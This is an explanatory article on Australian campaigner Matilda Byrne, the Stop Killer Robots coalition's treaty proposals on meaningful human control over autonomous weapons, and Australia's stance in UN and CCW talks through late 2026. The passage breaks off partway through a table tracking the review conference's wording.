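# Matilda Byrne and the campaign against autonomous weapons in Australia

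## Who Matilda Byrne is and what the campaign opposes

Matilda Byrne is an Australian campaigner who coordinates her country's branch of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. She has held the post at SafeGround, a small non-profit, since early 2019. She also teaches at RMIT University in Melbourne.

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing the specific target or the moment. The campaign calls such a weapon a "killer robot" when it works without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control means that a person decides on the use of force, with enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene. People disagree about how much is enough. The Australian government spends heavily on military autonomy and sees no need for new law, and Byrne's public work mostly aims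 to change its mind.

### One attack, step by step

One example is the loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that circles an area while searching for a target. *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an unsigned primer from SafeGround, refers to many reports that both sides in Ukraine use loitering munitions with autonomous functions.

Suppose a crew launches one over a stretch of road. The drone first detects a warm, moving object with a camera or heat sensor. Software then compares the reading with stored patterns and identifies the object as a military truck. If there are three trucks, the software selects one. Then the drone fires, which for this kind of weapon means diving at the truck and exploding.

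The critical functions are identifying, selecting and attacking targets. A drone that steers itself to a map reference while a person does all the targeting is therefore not an autonomous weapon in this sense, even though it has plenty of autonomy. Byrne (2026) makes the same distinction in *Red Lines & AI Warfare*. She notes the spread of self-piloting aircraft, submarines and tanks, but is most alarmed by algorithms that target and attack.

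With a human in the loop, the drone selects a truck, sends back what it has found and waits. *Rage Against The Machines*, an IBTimes UK news report on the campaign's launch in Britain, gives the usual test, that the system won't use lethal force until a human commands it. With a human on the loop, the drone acts by itself while somebody supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after launch. The crew has still chosen the road and the hour, and perhaps the kind of target, but no person has decided to strike that particular truck at that moment.

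Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), doubts that keeping a human in the loop resolves the concerns about autonomous weapons. He told the journalist Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban*, that waiting for human approval requires a reliable communications link to the weapon, and that a military with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted system. He also pointed to automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with what an automated system suggests. An operator who approves every target is formally in the loop but may have no effect on what the weapon attacks.

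The campaign chose its words to try to address that problem. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then the coalition's international coordinator, explained the choice in SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020). "Meaningful" is meant to ensure that the control has substance, and the campaign prefers "control" to "judgement" or "intervention" because those words imply a weaker role for the human.

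Byrne's definition of autonomous weapons has changed. In September 2020, she appeared on SafeGround's podcast in the episode *Matilda Byrne on Australia and Killer Robots* (Rodsted, 2020). According to the transcript, *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots* (SafeGround, 2025), she described weapons in which AI algorithms select the target and decide to kill, with no human who "oversees or intervenes". By February 2026, she was describing attacks triggered by sensor data, such as facial recognition, a heat imprint or an acoustic signature, without an operator determining exactly when, where or against what they happen.

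Read literally, the second version covers a drone with a supervisor on the loop, which the first excludes because somebody oversees it. The second also doesn't depend on AI, which may be an advantage because, as Wareham remarked, nobody has an agreed definition of AI. Her example of the "dumb end" of the problem was an explosive that an infrared sensor sets off when a person comes near. Such a device is an anti-personnel landmine, which a treaty already bans.

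In the 2020 interview, Byrne gave moral, legal and security reasons for banning the weapons. She found the concern about letting a machine make a decision over a human life among the most compelling.

### Byrne's path to the campaign

Byrne came to the subject through disarmament work. Her undated staff profile, SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne*, has her joining the organisation's committee in 2015, during her studies, and serving in communications and as secretary. She took a master's degree in international relations. When SafeGround assumed the leadership of the Australian campaign at the beginning of 2019, it appointed her coordinator. (The profile puts SafeGround's launch at the same moment, so the committee of 2015 presumably belonged to the same group in an earlier form.)

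According to the profile, her PhD is on humanitarian intervention, roughly the use of force by outside states to protect a population from atrocities. Since the PhD is not about autonomous weapons, her campaign writing should not be seen as a by-product of it.

Her teaching relates more closely to the campaign. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' author page *Matilda Byrne* (5 July 2023) lists her as a sessional lecturer, hired for particular teaching periods, at RMIT's Social and Global Studies Centre. Her courses there covered global governance, including disarmament, autonomous weapons and the role of civil society. She had also taken part in a partnership on regulating autonomous weapons under the UN75 Global Governance Forum.

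That page is also the latest dated evidence of her PhD, which was then still in progress. A more recent author note lists her as national coordinator, a sessional academic at RMIT and co-president of the Australian Peace and Security Forum, but does not mention the PhD, so the status of the degree is unclear. The note accompanies *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (2026), a reprint of her article first published in Declassified Australia on 3 February 2026.

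### SafeGround and the coalition

SafeGround works to reduce the harm from "legacy and emerging weapons". Legacy weapons are those left over from earlier wars, especially landmines, and emerging weapons include autonomous ones. Its podcast describes it as a small organisation that also works on human security, climate change and refugees. Its campaign page, *Fully autonomous weapons*, asked organisations interested in membership to write to Byrne directly.

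SafeGround joined the international coalition in January 2019 and coordinates the Australian part of it. The other Australian members, in its 2025 primer, are:

- Digital Rights Watch
- the Independent and Peaceful Australia Network (IPAN), to which SafeGround itself belongs
- the Medical Association for the Prevention of War
- Pax Christi Australia, a Catholic peace group
- two Quaker meetings, one for Canberra and its region and one for Victoria

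Apart from Digital Rights Watch, these are mostly peace and disarmament groups. The list includes no trade unions, technology companies or veterans' associations, although the campaign has sought support from people who work in technology.

The coalition dates from October 2012, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020), though the coalition's own speakers sometimes give 2013. Amnesty counted more than 165 organisations in 65 countries in 2020. SafeGround's 2025 primer gives more than 240 in 70 countries. That figure was probably already slightly out of date, because Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a United Nations meeting in May 2025 that it represented over 270, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives over 300.

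In 2025 the coalition also became a Swiss association with its own secretariat in Geneva. Until then, Mines Action Canada, a member of the movement against landmines, had managed its money and staff.

Nicole van Rooijen, who became the coalition's executive director in January 2025, writes in the annual report that it now also works on AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, while the treaty on autonomous weapons remains its main goal. Byrne's 2026 article discusses two such systems, Lavender and the Gospel, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of targets. By the definitions above, a tool that only produces a list is not an autonomous weapon, because the attack is a separate step. The objection that people approve machine suggestions too readily still applies to such tools, which is probably why the campaign has started working on them. But a treaty that covered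 only autonomous weapons could leave them out.

### How a small campaign works

In the 2020 interview, Byrne argued that Parliament had paid very little attention to autonomous weapons, which left the Department of Defence and the military to make the decisions behind closed doors. She said civil society's job is to create political will. She advised listeners to read about the subject, tell friends about it, and write to their local member of parliament asking for more scrutiny.

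Byrne was still asking for those letters four years later, when she updated the campaign's page for supporters, *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots* (Byrne, 2024). SafeGround also invites politicians to sign the coalition's Parliamentary Pledge, a promise to support negotiations on new international law. The coalition reports 41 new signatories from eight countries in 2025, none of them from Australia.

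The rest of the campaign's work is mostly talking to people, in person and online. In its first year the campaign held a photo stunt in central Melbourne, a roundtable there for interested groups and companies, a workshop at IPAN's conference in Darwin and a panel with Responsible AI Melbourne. It held an action at Parliament House in Canberra in February 2020. Then the pandemic moved most of its work online, including the launch of a report, *Australia Out of the Loop*.

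The podcast, *Stay in Command*, dates from the same months. John Rodsted hosted the episodes with Wareham and Byrne. Byrne hosted the "Tech Perspective" episode (SafeGround, 2020), interviewing Lizzie Silver, a senior data scientist at the Melbourne AI company Silverpond.

Technology workers matter to the campaign because, according to Byrne, many don't know that a sensor or algorithm they build for civilian use could go into a weapon. Others do know, and turn work down. She gave the example of an agricultural project to find and kill pests, which a developer might refuse because the same system could be used against people.

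Byrne tells students that she wants each university to adopt a written policy opposing lethal autonomous weapons and refusing to let its research contribute to them. She does not object to advanced AI research at universities, and she accepts that defence money and prestige attract universities. SafeGround set up a separate page for students who want to press for such a policy.

The best documented public event is a panel at UNSW in Sydney on 17 April 2019, where Byrne appeared with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, and Jessica Whyte, a political theorist. *Controlling killer robots*, UNSW's report of the evening, records that all three agreed that lethal autonomous weapons cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It also reports that supporters of the weapons argue that machines would follow the law more consistently than soldiers because emotion doesn't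 cloud their decisions, and that they could replace people in dangerous jobs such as clearing minefields.

Whyte answered with an example from that month's news. Soldiers in Khartoum, ordered to fire on thousands of protesters, had fired into the air instead. A machine would have had no emotions to hold it back, which supporters count as an advantage but Whyte considers part of the danger. She and Walsh also argued that a state will find it easier to start a war if it risks none of its own soldiers.

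The Khartoum example is a good counterexample to the claim that emotion only gets in the way. It is weaker against the claim about consistency, because soldiers have also fired on crowds. The panel's unanimity isn't much evidence of anything, since nobody on it defended the weapons. The report quotes Whyte at length and Walsh briefly, but it doesn't quote Byrne, and it misspells her name.

By Byrne's own description, the campaign has not worked very well so far. In February 2026, seven years after she started, she wrote that there was "barely any public or political debate" in Australia about its investment in military autonomy.

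### The forum in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons needs the support of governments other than Australia's. Governments discuss one mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and Byrne likes to cite it as proof that a weapon can be banned before it is used. The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Its Group of Governmental Experts does most of the detailed work. National delegations to the group meet in Geneva and, under the latest mandate, draft elements of a possible instrument. The group can prepare a text, but only the member states can decide to open negotiations on a treaty.

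The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a single member state can block a proposal. Talks on landmines began in the CCW, but the states that wanted a full ban eventually got around this by negotiating one elsewhere. Byrne said in 2020 that Russia was blocking the start of negotiations on autonomous weapons, and that an agreement within the CCW looked increasingly unlikely.

The review conference of November 2026 was the largest test so far. Halfway through, the coalition counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument, about three quarters of the membership if all 98 are parties. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting,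 describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Russia maintained its objections, and the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

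## The treaty Byrne asks for and the meaning of human control

The name Stop Killer Robots suggests a total ban, but the treaty Byrne asks for would leave many autonomous weapons legal. SafeGround sets out the terms in its 2025 primer, using the international coalition's own text. The proposal has three elements:

- a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force
- prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those that nobody can use with meaningful human control
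- positive obligations (things a state must actively do) to ensure meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons

This structure comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a paper by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School. The treaty would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, whether police or the military use it. The general obligation covers what states do rather than which machines they own, so that it also applies to weapons the drafters didn't foresee.

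### What makes control meaningful

In *Diplomatic Processes on Killer Robots* (2020), a SafeGround podcast episode, Byrne interviewed Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation on the coalition's steering committee. Minor said the problem was the commander's uncertainty once the weapon is active, and that limits on the area, the time and the kinds of target would reduce it.

The primer contains two tests for whether a weapon is under meaningful control. A weapon fails the first if its users can't limit where it operates and for how long. It fails the second if they can't predict or understand the external conditions that will trigger an attack.

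Limits on where and how long a weapon operates matter because conditions change after launch. A commander may have checked that a road was clear of civilians, but that check becomes less reliable the longer the weapon stays in the air. Docherty (2020) gives this reason for such limits in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of answers to common questions. On the second test, Minor said that users need to know what the weapon will do but don't need to understand its programming. The coalition is especially worried about weapons that apply force on the basis of machine learning, because users may be unable to predict or explain their effects.

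A weapon that passes both tests, and doesn't target people, still comes under the positive obligations, which the coalition would build from a list of components. The operator should understand the surroundings and the weapon, and have enough time to deliberate. The weapon should behave predictably and consistently, send back relevant information and allow a human to intervene after activation. Its use should be limited in area, duration and type of target, and there should be a limit on the time between the human's legal assessment and the strike. The coalition doesn't consider any of these components sufficient by itself, and leaves negotiators to decide which to make compulsory.

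Byrne and Minor both emphasize control at the point of use. Some governments, including Australia's, prefer to talk about control across the weapon's entire life cycle, from research to deployment. Minor objected that the laws of war place the decision with a commander about to attack a specific target, and that nobody can move it back to the design stage. She was also wary of relying on technical fixes such as remote recall or self-destruction. Governments had once proposed landmines and cluster munitions that would disable themselves, and she thought experience had shown that these were not a solution.

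### One munition, two missions

In a hypothetical operation, a crew sends a loitering munition over ten square kilometres of open country for twenty minutes to attack air-defence radars, which it finds by searching for a signal the crew knows. Later, the crew loads different software and sends the munition over a city for a day to attack people whose heat and outline match a stored profile of a fighter.

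The general obligation applies to both missions. The crew can meet it in the first because they know the ground and the signal, and little is likely to change in twenty minutes. In the second, nobody can assess a whole city and expect the assessment to hold for a day.

The prohibitions would allow the radar mission. Its sensors look for a radar, not for people, although the strike may well kill the radar's operators. The crew can also limit the area and time, and can say in advance what will trigger an attack. The treaty would forbid the mission over the city because it targets people, and the coalition wants that rule to hold even if a supervisor is watching and can stop the attack. It is less clear whether the munition used over the city is also uncontrollable. The crew let it fly for a day but could have set a shorter limit, so it passes the test on place and duration. But if its software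 learned the profile of a fighter from examples, the crew may be unable to predict whom it will pick, and it would fail the other test.

Positive obligations would then apply to the radar mission. The crew might have to check that no airport or weather radar nearby gives off a similar signal, and keep a way to abort. Meeting these obligations would not make the attack on people permissible, because the treaty already prohibits it. If the crew instead searched the city for military trucks, the obligations would presumably require a far smaller area and a shorter flight.

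Docherty describes the prohibitions as aimed at a weapon's design rather than the manner of its use, yet in this example the same drone is legal or illegal depending on its software. A state could declare a stock of radar hunters and quickly convert them by changing the software. The coalition proposes reporting requirements and verification measures, but inspectors can't see a target profile by looking at a drone, so verification would be much harder than for landmines.

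### The case for the treaty

Several of the campaign's arguments depend on what machines do badly, and those arguments would weaken if machines improved. One concerns distinction, the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians. In the 2020 interview that SafeGround published, Byrne gave the example of a child playing in the street who picks up a gun for two seconds to see what it is. A person would understand what is going on, but a machine that has learned to treat armed people as combatants may fire. She also described how a terrorist group might paint a red cross on its van to fool a weapon programmed to spare anything marked with that symbol.

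Byrne said a machine "simply could not" make such judgements. That was a bold prediction in 2020, and rapid progress in AI has since made it bolder. A system that recognises a curious child is no longer hard to imagine, though it would have to work through smoke and against an enemy trying to deceive it. Engineers could also reduce the other failures that worry campaigners, such as machine error, hacking and biased data that makes some groups more likely to be attacked.

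Proportionality is harder because the law requires a commander to weigh the expected military gain from an attack against the expected harm to civilians. Byrne argued that this takes knowledge of the whole conflict and involves values that nobody can quantify. A good enough machine might predict civilian deaths better than an officer could, but no sensor can detect how many deaths destroying a bridge is worth, so somebody still has to decide. Docherty adds that the law expects humans to apply it, even if a machine could replicate their judgement.

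Better technology would also answer only part of the argument about accountability. Byrne argues that commanders are responsible for crimes they could foresee and did nothing to prevent, and that nobody can foresee the errors of an opaque system. More transparent software would narrow this gap in accountability, but victims still couldn't hold the machine itself responsible.

The moral objection doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs. *Australia Out of the Loop* (Caldwell, 2020), a SafeGround report that Byrne edited, argues that delegating a decision to kill violates human dignity even if the machine can make ethical judgements. Byrne made a related point in Declassified Australia's *Killing by Algorithm* (2023), using the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and then making automated decisions about them. Correcting a biased data set wouldn't answer this objection,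 because the weapon would still reduce a person to data.

Better technology could even strengthen the security arguments. Byrne said that machines can go faster if no human needs to react, and the pace of war then escalates. Her interviewer, Rodsted, brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Fewer false alarms would help, but faster weapons would leave people less time to recognize one. Byrne also made Whyte and Walsh's point that war is easier to start without troops at risk. This seems right, but it is equally an argument against remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles, which the treaty wouldn't restrict.

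The central question is what to do if an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. Byrne doesn't accept that it will, and called the military's argument about precision flawed. If it did, most of the legal and humanitarian reasons would favour using it, and supporters of the treaty would have to accept some additional deaths to uphold the principle that people decide who is killed. They could also defend the prohibition on practical grounds. Docherty argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and strongly stigmatise the weapon. That argument doesn't require every banned use to be worse than the alternative.

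### From a pre-emptive ban to a mixed treaty

In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Goussac (2025) trace the demand to 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic called for a treaty against the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". In 2020, Caldwell, in a report, and Byrne, in her interview, still asked for a pre-emptive ban on these weapons.

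In its 2019 paper, the international coalition had already combined prohibitions with positive obligations, though it said only that the treaty "could" prohibit weapons that target people. By February 2020, Docherty was presenting that prohibition as part of the proposal. Minor told Byrne in October 2020 that one simple prohibition wouldn't work, because autonomy comes in many technologies and configurations rather than as a single kind of weapon.

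Byrne's writing moved gradually toward the two prohibitions now in the primer. In February 2021, she asked for a clear legal standard on human control over selecting targets and deciding to attack (Byrne, 2021). Her 2023 article for Declassified Australia mentioned prohibitions and possible obligations to limit how long and over what area a weapon may operate. In December 2024, she named the two prohibitions on a page that still included an older call to "ban these abhorrent weapons".

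The campaign's demand has changed less than its wording. Caldwell defined fully autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, so the 2020 demand never covered every weapon with autonomous targeting. The newer demand is stricter in one respect, because it prohibits weapons that target people even when a human has control. The main thing the campaign has dropped is the word "pre-emptive", which makes less sense now that armies are using autonomous weapons.

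The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, has reached nearly the same position. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, explicitly rules out a ban on all autonomous weapons. It calls for a ban on those that are unpredictable or target humans directly, and for limits on the targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use of the rest.

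The two proposals would agree on how to treat the radar mission and the city mission. They differ more in their reasoning. The ICRC bases its prohibitions on an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, while SafeGround justifies the prohibition on targeting people by appealing to human dignity. A state that doubts the dignity argument could therefore still support the ICRC's version. The ICRC also proposes no separate general obligation, and treats human control as the result of its prohibitions and limits.

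### Objections and replies

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, an article on military practice, says that nobody knows what the treaty's central term, "meaningful human control", means in practice, and that it may not be the best way to describe the human's role. Docherty replies that the law already relies on terms of this kind. For example, a commander can be liable for the crimes of subordinates under his or her "effective command and control", and courts and governments have clarified such standards over time.

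That is a fair reply for lawyers, but less so for engineers, who have to know whether a weapon will be legal before they build it. Courts usually clarify a standard after something has gone wrong. The coalition's components help, but they contain no numbers, so they don't settle whether a munition may search for twenty minutes or two hours. This objection applies much less to the prohibition on targeting people, because that prohibition doesn't depend on how much control is enough.

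Another complaint is that a ban comes too late. *I, Killer Robot*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, calls an outright ban "increasingly unrealistic" because many militaries already use these weapons. It cites Kargu-2 drones that allegedly hunted retreating soldiers in Libya in March 2020, and Saker Scout drones that reportedly made limited strikes in Ukraine without human oversight. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, adds that autonomy appeals to armies because the weapons can keep working after losing their communications link and make up for a shortage of soldiers.

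The mixed treaty meets much of this objection. Docherty expects it not to affect missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which choose targets by sensor but fire at munitions, work within tight limits and allow a human override. The campaign can also cite landmines and cluster munitions, which many states banned after decades of use and which are now better precedents than blinding lasers. Byrne said in 2020 that blinding lasers "were never made", but the ICRC claims only that the ban came before their use became widespread. The rest of the objection concerns weapons that target people, since the treaty would prohibit exactly what happened in Libya, if the reports are right.

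Blanchard has a different worry, about a debate he calls "ban or bust". He and Goussac interviewed officials from every regional group in the UN and found that governments were weighing many options, including political declarations and guidance on existing law. The campaign's mixed proposal is more flexible than a total ban, but it still requires binding law, and Minor said the campaign couldn't settle for anything less.

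Another fear is that a treaty would restrain only the states that obey it. The Strategist piece warns that UN resolutions will do little to dissuade authoritarian states from misusing the weapons, because the resolutions aren't binding. That is a reason to want a treaty, although a state can refuse to join one or break it. Docherty answers that a treaty also influences states that haven't joined, and Minor argues that willing states should set the standard and bring others along later. Byrne adds that a ban would make it harder for others to put such weapons together, because no industry would have developed them first.

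These replies are plausible in the long run but don't help an army that faces autonomous weapons next year. The stronger reply is that the treaty would restrict less than critics suppose. Its members could still, under certain conditions, use autonomous weapons against radars, vehicles and incoming missiles. They couldn't use them to hunt soldiers, which could be a serious loss for a country short of troops.

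Finally, Baker objects that a human who approves each target may simply trust the machine. Docherty agrees that flipping a switch isn't control, and the coalition would require understanding, information and time to think. Those conditions make rubber-stamping less likely, but an officer with plenty of time can still defer to the machine. The coalition's paper also covers only weapons whose target "is determined by sensor processing, not by humans", so a government could say that its weapon falls outside that definition because an approving officer determines the target. The general obligation might still cover such a weapon, because it applies to any use of force.

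### The survey of officer cadets

SafeGround's primer also cites, without details, a finding that Australian military cadets became less willing to deploy with autonomous systems as human control decreased. The finding comes from Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). In early 2019, their group surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The Department of Defence funded the research.

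The survey asked respondents whether they would deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots, for each of four levels of autonomy. The table shortens the wording given in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes...* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021).

| Robot's autonomy | Response |
|---|---|
| A human controls every function | 3.3% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| A human controls it, but it performs some preprogrammed functions | 6.0% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
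| It decides how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% willing or somewhat willing |
| It sets its own tasks in any environment, with no human input, and learns from its mistakes | 41.9% (Navy), 48.2% (Army) and 50% (Air Force) unwilling or somewhat unwilling |

The primer's sentence is accurate. Galliott and Wyatt go further and write that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with the most autonomous robot, but in their own figures, weighted by the size of each service, about 47% were unwilling. They may have counted undecided respondents as well, as they did when describing Army cadets' discomfort with the third level.

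The third level most resembles a loitering munition searching a set area, and a slim majority would deploy with it. The robot at the fourth level is far more capable and erratic than a weapon needs to be for the treaty to prohibit it. Because the robot's skills change along with the human's role, the survey can't show how much of the drop comes from the loss of human control alone.

Among the cadets, 75.5% rated loss of control an important risk, compared with 59.4% for accountability. Safety (83%) and accurate targeting (over 86%) scored higher. A companion paper by Galliott and Wyatt reports that these future officers would need reliable decision-making and a real ability to monitor the systems "nominally under their command". These requirements are close to what the coalition asks for in its positive obligations.

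The survey gives much less support to the prohibition on targeting people. Between 83% and 89% of cadets thought it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, but fewer than 12% said the same about harm to enemy combatants, the people the prohibition would most often protect.

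## Australia's position in the United Nations talks

Australia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons when Byrne took up her post in 2019. By 2025 its delegations had become more cooperative, but they still hadn't accepted her main demand.

### From "premature" to "remains to be convinced"

In the interview SafeGround recorded in 2020, Byrne said Australia had been calling a ban premature for years. She took this to mean the government wanted to keep the option of developing the weapons itself. She also criticised General Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, for saying there was never one answer to where a human would be involved. Her complaint was that Australia wouldn't commit to human control at any point. Taken alone, Campbell's remark is fairly harmless, since people control a missile defence system and a loitering munition at different points.

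Answering questions from the Labor MP Josh Wilson in August 2021, the Department of Defence called a ban or any other new legal framework "premature, as there is a lack of consensus and understanding of the technology". It added that the weapons might save lives by reducing casualties and collateral damage.

The second half of that answer could stop applying as people come to understand the technology. A lack of consensus is a weaker reason for a state to withhold support, because its own refusal contributes to that lack.

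In *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, McNabb (2021) argued that a ban was overdue. The statement, issued in the names of Angus McNabb and SafeGround rather than Byrne, is dated 2 December 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which member states hold about every five years. McNabb said that in the expert group that September, the Australian delegation had offered helpful changes to minor wording but rejected any language that set limits on autonomy. He grouped Australia with Russia, the United States and Britain, and worried that AUKUS, its new security pact with the latter two, would keep its position the same.

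Labor won office in May 2022, and Byrne's next assessment, in July 2023, was more favourable. In *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, she wrote that Australia had acted "more constructively than previously" in that year's expert group. It had endorsed possible measures on the weapons' design, development, deployment and use, but insisted that the measures must not reflect a legal requirement, and it "remains to be convinced new international law is required".

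Byrne found this inadequate because existing law was written before anyone had conceived of such autonomy. She also quoted two Labor MPs, Andrew Leigh and Maria Vamvakinou, who had criticised the policy in 2021 while in opposition. Labor was in government and running the policy by the time she quoted them.

The Australian government "remains to be convinced", which leaves it room to change its mind. SafeGround described the position more strongly in its 2025 primer, writing that Australia insists new law is not required. The difference matters to the campaign because it hopes to persuade the government.

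In August 2024, Byrne argued that Australia should go beyond changing its vote and advocate a binding instrument at the UN Summit of the Future that September. She made the argument in *Autonomous Weapons Must Be Controlled Urgently* (Byrne, 2024), a policy brief for the University of Melbourne's Initiative for Peacebuilding. The UN Secretary-General had already urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

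### Two resolutions in 2024

Australia supports international work on military AI, as long as it doesn't lead directly to binding rules. In October 2024 it co-sponsored the draft resolution in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which covers military AI in general. Foreign Minister Penny Wong backed the resolution in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate*. She also backed the summit that led to it, a meeting on responsible military AI that South Korea and the Netherlands started.

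The General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. In its primer, SafeGround accuses certain states, including Australia, of trying to reduce the resolution's scope and of curtailing its ambition, but cites no drafts or statements to support this.

Australia's later statement is at least consistent with the charge. The resolution set up informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members, and Australia spoke there in May 2025 on behalf of 21 states. In *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2025), the group welcomed the sponsors' assurance that the consultations would support the mandate of the CCW's expert group. It described them as a chance to inform other countries about the Geneva work and invite them to join the CCW. Australia clearly wanted the New York meetings to stay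 secondary, but its approval of the result doesn't settle whether it had pressed for narrower wording during the drafting.

### Australia's case for the CCW

The same statement contains Australia's fullest defence of the Geneva talks. The 21 states argued that the expert group has military, technical and legal specialists and years of work to build on, and that states that haven't joined the CCW can attend as observers. Above all, they called the group the best chance of an outcome that "could achieve universal acceptance by States". They said a process outside it "would take us backwards rather than forwards".

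Byrne and SafeGround want a forum that includes every country from the start. Roughly a third of the UN's members don't belong to the CCW. They can usually speak as observers, but they can't block decisions, and the power to block has been decisive in these talks.

States also disagree about observers' right to speak. Russia has argued for several years that the CCW's rules give non-governmental organisations no automatic right to do so. In a joint paper of November 2025, Australia (2025) defended the full participation of observers, which would include the campaign that criticises Australia.

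The CCW, Australia's preferred forum, functioned poorly at its annual meeting that month. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. In a working paper for the meeting, Australia (2025) deeply regretted the shortened format and demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics", but remained "convinced that the CCW is equipped to address new weapons technologies".

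The paper also reaffirms Australia's "unwavering commitment" to ending the harm from anti-personnel mines and to the treaty that bans them. Countries negotiated that treaty outside the CCW, so Australia can't object in principle to leaving the forum. It can only argue that leaving would be a mistake in the case of autonomous weapons.

### The talks in 2026

Only Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil spoke more often than Australia at the expert group's session in March 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's own monitoring project. Frequent speaking is weak evidence of a state's aims, since Austria was pushing for a treaty and Russia was resisting one.

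By early September the project had counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and 76 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. The second count is more informative because those states had accepted a particular text as a starting point. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its parties. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument, so they are not among the 130.

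The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, which the group had failed to agree on for years, and affirms that complying with the law requires control and human judgement.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, shows what was left out of the report to reach agreement. Brazil complained that the report had lost references to reliability, predictability and traceability that every earlier draft contained. The ICRC regretted that both prohibitions it proposes, which are close to Byrne's, were missing. Australia did not speak in this debate.

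In October, seven states formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol, with a draft due in 2027. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists New Zealand among the seven but not Australia. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, so Australia voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. A vote in favour would not have committed Australia to a treaty, since an "instrument" can be non-binding. The resolution also kept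 the work in the CCW, Australia's preferred forum.

Australia's position differs from that of Russia and the United States, although Powell comes close to treating them as identical when he lists the three countries together as opponents of new binding law. Unlike Australia, Russia and the United States were prepared to vote against a call for negotiations. Australia also has a practical reason to avoid small minorities in the General Assembly. It is a candidate for a Security Council seat in 2029–30, and the Assembly elects the Council's non-permanent members.

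### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over its agenda, which Russia blocked. The table draws on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who followed the wording through the week and whose newsletter strongly favours a treaty.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
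| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
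| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

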